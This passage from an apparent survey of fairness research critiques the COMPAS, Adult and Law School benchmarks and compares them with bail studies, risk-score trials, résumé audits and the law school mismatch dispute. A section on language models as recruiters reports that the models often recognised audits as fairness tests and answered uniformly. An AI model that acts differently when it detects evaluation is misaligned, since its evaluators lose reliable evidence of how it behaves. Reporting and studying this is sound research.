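Researchers add further errors when they prepare the data. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 experiments in 142 papers and found that researchers commonly drop small racial groups or merge them into one. For 47 of the experiments, the papers and code did not make clear which attributes the researchers had treated as sensitive. In COMPAS, comparing only black and white defendants removes 894 of the 6,172 people in the smaller file, or about one in seven.

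Merging all the non-white students in the Law School data into one group produces an effect of race that may not be accurate for any of the groups merged. Wightman reports bar pass rates of 97% for white students, 92% for Asian American students and 78% for black students, so the gaps with white students are 5 and 19 points. A merged group with equal numbers of Asian American and black students would have a pass rate of 85% and a gap of 12 points. If three quarters of the merged group were Asian American, the gap would be 8.5 points, even with the same pass rates for Asian American and black students.

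A counterfactual that changes a white student to the merged category "non-white" also gives the student a weighted average of several groups' records, and the weights depend on who is in the sample. Two researchers who use the same equations on different extracts can therefore correct a student's predicted grade by different amounts.

### The $50,000 threshold in Adult

In 1994, an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile in the United States, but at the 88th for black people and the 89th for women, according to Ding and colleagues. A model can therefore be accurate for these groups by predicting a low income for nearly all their members. An ordinary logistic regression was right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of black people and 92.7% of women. The higher accuracy for these two groups is unusual, since models often perform worse for disadvantaged groups.

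Ding and colleagues' reconstruction of Adult includes each person's actual income, so they could vary the threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000. They compared three methods for achieving demographic parity: altering the data before training, constraining the training, and adjusting the predictions afterwards. Achieving parity reduced accuracy considerably more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. As the threshold rose, the method that constrains training became increasingly unequal in how well it detected high earners in the two groups. At high thresholds, so few people counted as high earners that the margins of error made it hard to compare the methods on this measure.

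A causal estimate also depends on the threshold. Suppose men's incomes follow a bell curve with an average of $30,000 and a spread of $12,000, and being female lowers each woman's income by exactly $5,000.

| Threshold | Men above it | Women above it | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 66% | 50% | 16 points | 2.0 |
| $50,000 | 4.8% | 1.9% | 3 points | 2.6 |

The effect of sex in dollars is the same in both rows, but raising the income threshold makes it look much smaller in percentage points and larger as an odds ratio. Zhang, Wu and Wu dismissed a direct effect of 2.5 points in Adult because it was below their limit of 5 points, and Nabi and Shpitser required an odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05. Whether an effect passes either test therefore depends partly on the income threshold that Becker and Kohavi chose in the 1990s.

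Researchers who analyse COMPAS scores also choose a cut-off. ProPublica grouped together scores of 5 and above, while Rho and colleagues grouped together those above 5. Bao and colleagues call such thresholds arbitrary and point out that psychologists who test risk instruments for bias examine the full range of scores. Rearrest can be uncommon even among people with the highest scores, as in a Kentucky study of a different tool, where 26% of them were rearrested.

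### A replacement for Adult

To replace Adult, Ding and colleagues built new datasets from the American Community Survey, a legally mandatory survey that the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Their software package, folktables, offers five prediction tasks: income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and commuting time. Each task has separate data for every state and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018. The 2018 data for the income task cover about 1.66 million people.

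In the new data, the methods' results varied by state, so a test on one table can establish little about a method. The method that alters the data before training reduced the racial gap in predicted incomes by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Adjusting predictions after training lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. A predictor that satisfied demographic parity in one state could violate it in another.

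Results were much steadier over time. A predictor trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its racial gap hardly changed. This is somewhat reassuring because *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* found large swings in fairness when it simulated changes in the share of high earners, though it measured unfairness differently.

For causal research, the new income data solve only some of Adult's problems. They are recent and much larger, and researchers can choose another threshold. But to make the task resemble Adult, Ding and colleagues kept nearly the same filters on working hours and income, which still exclude people without paid work. The employment task has no such filter, so a researcher could use it to study whether sex affects who works at all, but none of the tasks records an employer's decision.

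Ding and colleagues had not yet tried causal methods on these data. Several later causal papers still used the old table, including the 2025 tests of FairPFN and CausalFT and the 2026 study of robustness. Outside causal research, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on reliable machine learning, reports experiments on three of the new tasks and also on Adult and COMPAS, because those two are "de facto" benchmarks. Using both old and new data is a sensible compromise, since it keeps the results comparable with earlier ones and shows whether they hold on better data.

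### Missing students and rescaled grades

Of the 27,478 law students who let the Law School Admission Council obtain their results, 4,375 have no bar result. The table that Kusner and colleagues used leaves out 5,688 of the 27,478. The missing students matter if race affects who drops out of law school or never takes the exam.

Suppose 10% of group 0 and 25% of group 1 have no bar result, and that among students with a result, 97% of group 0 and 78% of group 1 passed. The gap in recorded pass rates is 19 percentage points. If all the students with missing results would have failed in group 0 and passed in group 1, the true gap would be 4 points, and in the opposite case it would be 39. These are extremes, but an analyst who deletes the incomplete rows is assuming that the missing students would have passed at the same rate as the others in their group.

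Rescaling every school's grades to the same average and spread, as Wightman did, can create an effect of race on grades even when race doesn't affect exam performance. A student who would score 70 on an exam common to all schools gets a rescaled grade of +1 at a school where students average 60 with a spread of 10, but −1 at a school where they average 80 with the same spread. If a special admissions programme gives a black applicant a place at the second school, and the same applicant would have gone to the first school if white, race lowers the grade by 2 without affecting what the student knows or how anyone marks exams. An analyst whose data doesn't record the school will call this a direct effect of race on performance.

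Wightman's later adjustment for the LSAT scores and college grades of each school's students should undo much of this distortion, but it also makes LSAT scores part of the outcome. The adjustment itself raises the grades of students at schools with high average scores, so a model that treats the LSAT as a mediator may overestimate the indirect effect.

### Can a benchmark be purely technical?

Many researchers who use COMPAS know about these errors. Their best defence is that they use the data to compare algorithms, not to study courts. Methods tested on the same dataset are subject to the same errors, and a shared dataset lets readers compare a new method with older ones.

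In *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues present FAIM, a method that adjusts scores to reach a compromise between three fairness criteria that generally can't all hold at once. They acknowledge the criticism by Bao and colleagues and accept that biased labels are a concern in criminal justice. They still use COMPAS because they want to compare their results with the best-known proof that the criteria conflict, which was built around that case.

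The defence works for some questions. A table of scores, groups and outcomes is enough to find out whether FAIM moves scores towards the criterion a user selects, or how long it takes to run, even if the outcomes are wrong. But from the same data, Zehlike and colleagues conclude that "women are treated too harshly by the algorithm" and that young people seem to be treated too gently. Their abstract also suggests that FAIM could help to meet legal duties in criminal proceedings. These are claims about courts or the tools they use, and the ones about women and young people rely on rearrest as the measure of who deserved a high score.

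The same flaw in a dataset doesn't always affect two methods equally. In the invented policing example, the groups reoffend equally often, but police rearrest group 1 twice as often. A predictor that ranks everyone in group 1 above everyone in group 0 puts a rearrested person above one with no new arrest about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. It puts a reoffender above a non-reoffender 50% of the time, the same as guessing. A method that removes the influence of group membership will therefore seem to lose accuracy, though it has lost only information about the police. Published comparisons of fairness and accuracy on COMPAS may include some of this apparent loss, but rearrest data can't show how much.

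Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use criminal justice data as a generic test. They blame its popularity partly on computer science conferences, where reviewers expect familiar datasets and authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment, so they choose whatever is freely available. In some submissions, authors treated a high-risk prediction as the desirable outcome because the file codes it as "positive". Bao and colleagues want reviewers to encourage well-designed simulations instead.

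The defence has a further problem when applied to causal methods. A researcher can test an ordinary algorithm on COMPAS without considering what the columns mean, but to estimate a direct effect they have to decide whether race influences criminal records and whether anything unrecorded influences both records and rearrest. Those decisions are claims about policing in Broward County, and they can change which of two causal methods ranks higher.

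## Studies designed to measure discrimination in courts, hiring and law schools

Economists and legal scholars have studied the same three areas with data on particular decisions, such as whether a judge releases a defendant or an employer answers an application. Their studies differ from the benchmark studies in whether the data identify who made the decision, what changes a person's race or sex (or how others perceive it), and whether researchers can see what happened to everyone afterwards.

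### Bail judges in New York

Between 2008 and 2013, judges in New York City released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of black defendants before trial, according to an analysis of 595,186 cases in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022). Arnold, Dobbie and Hull say a defendant has *misconduct potential* if he or she would miss a court date or be arrested again once released. They measure discrimination as the gap in release rates that remains between white and black defendants with the same misconduct potential.

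Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, which is also a problem in the COMPAS data. Arnold and colleagues address this by using the city's rota for bail judges. Defendants appear before whoever is on duty, so judges who work in the same courtroom in the same period see similar defendants. Some of the 268 judges nevertheless release far more of them than others.

An invented example shows how this helps.

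1. For each judge, find the share of black defendants released and the share of those released who then misbehave. Suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% see misconduct rates of 28%, 32% and 36%.
2. Extend the line to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The misconduct rate would be 40%, so 40% of all black defendants have misconduct potential. Suppose the same procedure gives 20% for white defendants.
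3. Take one judge who sees 100 defendants of each race. The judge releases 82 white defendants, of whom 10 misbehave, and 69 black defendants, of whom 18 misbehave.
4. Compare defendants with the same potential. Of the 80 white defendants who would behave well, the judge released 72, or 90%. Of the 60 such black defendants, the judge released 51, or 85%. Among those who would misbehave, the judge released 10 of 20 white defendants (50%) and 18 of 40 black defendants (45%).

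The raw gap is 13 percentage points, but the gap at equal risk is only 5.

In the real data, Arnold and colleagues estimated that 34.6% of white and 43.6% of black defendants had misconduct potential. The release gap within the same courtroom and period was 6.8 percentage points, of which 4.2 remained between defendants of equal risk. This was the lowest of three estimates, which differ in how they extend the line. The other two were both 5.4 points. By the method that gave the lowest estimate, 87% of the judges favoured white defendants.

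When the researchers also held criminal history and the charge fixed, the gap fell from 4.2 to 3.5 points. A COMPAS analyst would normally make this adjustment and call the reduction an indirect effect. Arnold and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their main estimate. If police have given black defendants longer records than their conduct warrants, a judge who relies on records will detain more black defendants who pose no extra risk, and adjusting for the record would hide these extra detentions.

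The method also avoids the dispute over whether race can be a cause, because it relies on variation between judges and doesn't require anyone to imagine the same defendant with a different race. However, the 4.2-point difference doesn't show why judges treated the groups differently. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, an earlier study by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, looked at defendants whom judges only just released. If judges hold black defendants to a stricter standard, the black defendants in this borderline group should misbehave less often than the white ones. That test can detect prejudice or false stereotypes, but it misses *statistical discrimination*, in which a judge uses race as an accurate guide to average risk. Using a more detailed model of how judges decide, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found evidence of both kinds of discrimination in New York.

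The 4.2-point estimate depends on the extended line, but less than one might expect, because some judges release nearly everyone. Without the extension, what the data imply about judges who release about 90% of defendants puts the gap at equal risk between 4 and 7 points. The gap would disappear only if 51.6% of black defendants had misconduct potential, 17 points more than the estimate for white defendants.

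The method also requires that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release, so a large bail payment must not itself make people behave better. Misconduct includes rearrest, so if police arrest released black defendants more readily for the same conduct, the estimated difference in risk is too large, and 4.2 points probably understates the gap between people who behave alike. Arnold and colleagues say that they measure only what bail decisions add to discrimination elsewhere. They expect that a plaintiff in a disparate impact case would need this kind of evidence but might not win with it alone.

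### Trials of a risk score

Studies of COMPAS examine the score but not its use in court. Researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab have studied the use of another tool in court, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation about bail.

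In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff showed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to the official setting bail only when the case number was even. Nobody involved in a case could choose its number, so this amounted to random assignment. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first 1,891 cases. They found little effect on bail decisions overall or on racial differences in them, and some sign that the PSA widened the gap between men and women. Without the PSA, 29% of non-white men and 24% of white men had to pay cash bail, compared with 30% and 27% with it.

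Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarised the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Officials' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among people with the second-highest score for new crime, the share released on a signed promise without payment fell from 58% to 45%. But the PSA made no detectable difference to new crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Danser and colleagues suspect that the scores predicted poorly and that bail decisions seldom affect what people do. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would behave differently because of the bail decision.

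The trial varied whether officials had the PSA score, but it did not vary defendants' race. If officials had treated black defendants equally unfairly with and without the score, the racial gaps would have been the same in both halves of the trial. The result is therefore good evidence that the score neither reduced nor increased racial gaps in Dane County, but almost no evidence about whether those gaps were discriminatory.

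A second trial, in four Utah counties, comes closer to solving the problem of missing columns. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases. Judges made the first bail decision without a hearing, based on the charges, the arresting officer's written statement, any criminal history they looked up and, in a random half of cases, the PSA. The researchers obtained the same material, whereas analysts of COMPAS lack most of the 137 questionnaire answers.

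Complete files matter for estimating the effect of race as an official perceives it. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) estimates this effect on prosecutors' charging decisions in about 20,000 felony arrests. It compares people who have already been arrested, which works if the researcher can adjust for everything else in the file that differs by race and affects the charge. Imai and colleagues instead used their files to work out when showing judges the PSA improves decisions, under different views about how harmful crime and detention are.

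### When judges overrule the score

The two trials also show how far a court can depart from a score. In Dane County, officials went against the PSA's recommendation in about 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). Ben-Michael and colleagues could not observe how people given cash bail would have behaved without it, so they calculated the range of possible results. They still concluded that following the PSA automatically would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail, especially on non-white people.

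The judges in Utah were harsher. When they did not see the PSA, they set cash bail against its recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases, or about 80% of the cases in which it recommended release. When they did see it, the figures were 46.1% and about 72%.

A racial gap in a score can shrink or grow before it affects a defendant, which makes it harder to infer what judges in Broward County did from the 17.5-point gap in the COMPAS vendor's predictions.

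*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes from differences between judges, so their results depend on assumptions like those of the New York study.

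Judges may also apply the same recommendation unevenly. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed decisions even though the predictions of risk stayed the same. In a 2023 draft, Albright reports that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between black and white defendants with identical scores, which an analyst could not have detected from the scores alone.

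In sentencing, a score just above the cut-off for "low risk" raised the chance of imprisonment by 6 to 7 percentage points, according to an abstract for a 2019 talk by Doleac. But *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, apparently because they had other aims, and that the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Simulations for an earlier version suggested that racial disparities might have increased slightly if judges had always followed the recommendations. The largest change would have been more imprisonment of defendants under 23 relative to older ones.

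### Résumés with different names

Employers are easier to test than judges because researchers can send them fictitious applications. In the best-known experiment, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 résumés, randomly giving each a name common among either white or black Americans. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the difference at about 3.2 percentage points, above a callback rate of 6.5% for black names. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a better résumé also helped white applicants substantially but brought no comparable gain for black applicants.

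*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average. This effect varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A follow-up, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), attributes nearly half of the lost replies to the most discriminatory fifth of companies.

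For sex, by contrast, J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* reports no significant difference between men and women overall, although some companies favoured women and others favoured men. Opposite preferences therefore cancelled out on average among real American employers, as they did in Plečko and Bareinboim's invented company. The same effect could hide employers' preferences in Adult.

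Randomly assigning names to résumés avoids most of the problems with studies of Adult. The names are unrelated to the rest of the résumé, so nothing confounds their effect, and the researcher records whether each application gets a reply. The estimate is the direct effect of the name on a known employer's decision. Calling it an effect of race requires assuming that employers notice the name and infer race and little else from it. Employers can also infer a family's wealth from a name, and random assignment cannot separate that effect from the effect of race.

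The experiments also measure only one step in getting a job, so they don't show who would have been hired or at what salary. Arnold and colleagues add that giving both applicants identical qualifications leaves out disadvantages that work through qualifications. If a company requires a diploma that the job doesn't need, as Duke Power did, it will treat two applicants with the same diploma alike, and the experiment will find no discrimination.

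Identifying individual companies that discriminate is harder than estimating the average gap. Each company received at most 1,000 applications. If half had black names and a quarter of all applications got a reply, chance alone would typically move a company's estimated gap by about 2.7 percentage points, which is more than the average gap. In an earlier version of their paper, Kline and colleagues used a method designed to limit false accusations and classified 23 companies as discriminating against black applicants. The expected error rate was 5%, or about one of the 23 companies.

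### Language models as recruiters

Gao and colleagues gave the same kind of test to 14 language models. They wrote pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for the name, matched them to 6,006 real job postings, and asked each model for a yes-or-no answer on whether to call the candidate. With a model at its most predictable setting, researchers can see the answers to both versions of a profile without the first affecting the second, which they cannot do with a human employer.

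The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, returned a yes only for the white name in 953 pairs and only for the black name in 443. The difference is 510 of 24,024 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues say this exceeds the gap among human employers, which they give as 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. But the published abstract by Kline and colleagues reports a gap of 2.1 points among human employers, the same as the model's.

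None of the 13 models released since then significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that companies changed how they train models after 2023, which is plausible, but their evidence for the earlier bias comes from a single model.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. They planned 36 comparisons between white applicants and other groups, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons. The gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. To check that their method could detect bias, they planted a disparity of 0.5 positions in some of the triage rankings and recovered 0.48. Smaller planted disparities were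 harder to detect, so the tests could have missed a small bias.

Their more troubling finding is that models often identified the request as a test. When given the same application under four names side by side, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked afterwards what the request had been for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases, without any hint. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties were not specific to race. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models gave that explanation only 2% of the time. Gao and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they gave their models one candidate at a time.

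Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.11 positions, an effect about as large as, or larger than, any effect of race or sex in the study. If the order of applications happened to differ by race, it could bias an employer's shortlist.

Both experiments test general models with short instructions, not products that employers use. Such products may combine a model with other software, and recruiters may ignore their advice, as judges ignore risk scores. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software is widely used, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against black applicants, women and older workers.

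### The dispute over law school mismatch

No comparable experiment exists for law schools. The best-known dispute over race in legal education concerns affirmative action, and specialists on each side used the bar passage study that the Law School benchmark comes from. They had far more of its data than most fairness researchers use, including the group each student's law school belonged to, law school grades, graduation, attempts at the bar exam and answers to questionnaires.

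In 2004 the law professor Richard Sander argued in the *Stanford Law Review* that racial preferences harm many of the black students they are meant to help. Preferences place students among classmates with much higher test scores and college grades. Under Sander's *mismatch* hypothesis, these students learn less than they would elsewhere, get low grades and fail the bar exam more often. In his regressions, law school grades predicted success in the exam much better than the school's selectivity did. He estimated that ending preferences would produce about 8% more black lawyers each year, even though fewer black students would enter law school.

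Daniel Ho replied in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005 that Sander should not have held law school grades fixed, because they depend partly on which school a student attends and are therefore a mediator between the school and the bar exam. Suppose two students have the same LSAT score and college grades, and both finish in the middle of their class, one at a highly selective school and the other at a less selective one. The first had stronger competition and so probably knows more law. Comparing the two at equal grades doesn't show how either school affected its student. A student who moved to a less selective school might also rank higher without learning any more.

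Ho instead matched students who had similar records when they entered law school but attended different groups of schools. Black students at more selective schools were no less likely to pass the bar. This method avoids controlling for law school grades, which are a mediator, but leaves a possible confounder. Admissions officers read essays and references, which the data do not include. If selective schools pick the more promising of two applicants with the same scores, their students would do better at any school, and this could hide harm from mismatch.

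Ian Ayres and Richard Brooks, also writing in 2005, tried to get around that difficulty by using the questionnaires, which asked students about their first choice of school. Some students were admitted to their first choice but went to another school, often a less selective one. Their first choice had judged them good enough, so they should resemble the students who accepted such offers. Ayres and Brooks found no persuasive evidence that affirmative action had reduced black students' chances of becoming lawyers. Sander read the same comparison as support for mismatch. Both readings are uncertain because students may turn down their first choice for reasons, such as money or family, that also affect how they do in law school.

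In 2008, Jesse Rothstein and Albert Yoon used two comparisons that probably err in opposite directions. One compares black students at more and less selective schools, and can hide harm for the reason just given. The other compares black and white students with the same entering scores. The black students usually attend more selective schools because of admissions preferences, but this comparison also counts the effects of every other disadvantage they face as effects of mismatch. For black students with moderate or strong entering records, neither comparison showed that mismatch lowered graduation or bar passage. There was some evidence of harm among those with the weakest records. But the black-white comparison is least reliable for this group, because many of these black students would not have entered any law school without preferences, and the few white students with equally weak scores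 who did get in may have had unusual strengths.

The extra columns helped researchers see that it was a mistake to hold law school grades fixed, and narrowed the dispute to students with weak entering records. Researchers still could not settle the dispute, because students and schools had chosen each other and nobody recorded all their reasons. The data also put schools into six broad groups, so nobody could compare particular schools. The specialists were partly answering different questions, too. Ho asked what would happen to a student who attended another school, while Sander's 8% is for a country in which every school has changed its admissions at once.

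The usual benchmark models of the Law School dataset leave out which school a student attended, so researchers cannot use them to state or test the mismatch hypothesis.

### How the designs compare

| Evidence | Is the decision-maker identified? | What varies? | Are outcomes seen for everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS benchmark | Only the software, with no judge | Race, inside a causal model | No, detention can prevent rearrest |
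| Adult benchmark | No | Sex, inside a causal model | No, people without paid work are missing |
| Law School benchmark | No | Race and sex, inside a causal model | No, rejected applicants are missing |
| New York bail study | Yes, 268 judges | The judge, through the rota | No, estimated for detained defendants |
| Trials of the PSA | Yes | Whether the judge sees the score | No, behaviour is seen only under the actual bail decision |
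| Résumé experiments | Yes, the employer | The name, at random | Yes for replies, no for hiring or pay |
| Tests of language models | Yes, the model | The name, in identical profiles | Yes for the model's answers, with no real hiring |
| Law school mismatch | Partly, by group of schools | The school attended, through choices by students and schools | No, rejected applicants and some bar results are missing |

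The résumé experiments measure discrimination most convincingly, because the researchers varied the signal of race themselves and knew which employer responded, but their result is also the narrowest. The 2.1-point gap in replies from large companies cannot be converted into a share of the 20-point income gap between men and women in Adult, or of any racial gap in pay, because the experiments did not measure promotion, salaries or who applies for which jobs.

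The New York study covers real defendants and a decision with serious consequences, but its method applies to courts that assign judges roughly at random and have some judges who release nearly everyone. To repeat the study in Broward County, a researcher would have to add each defendant's judge and release decision to ProPublica's table.
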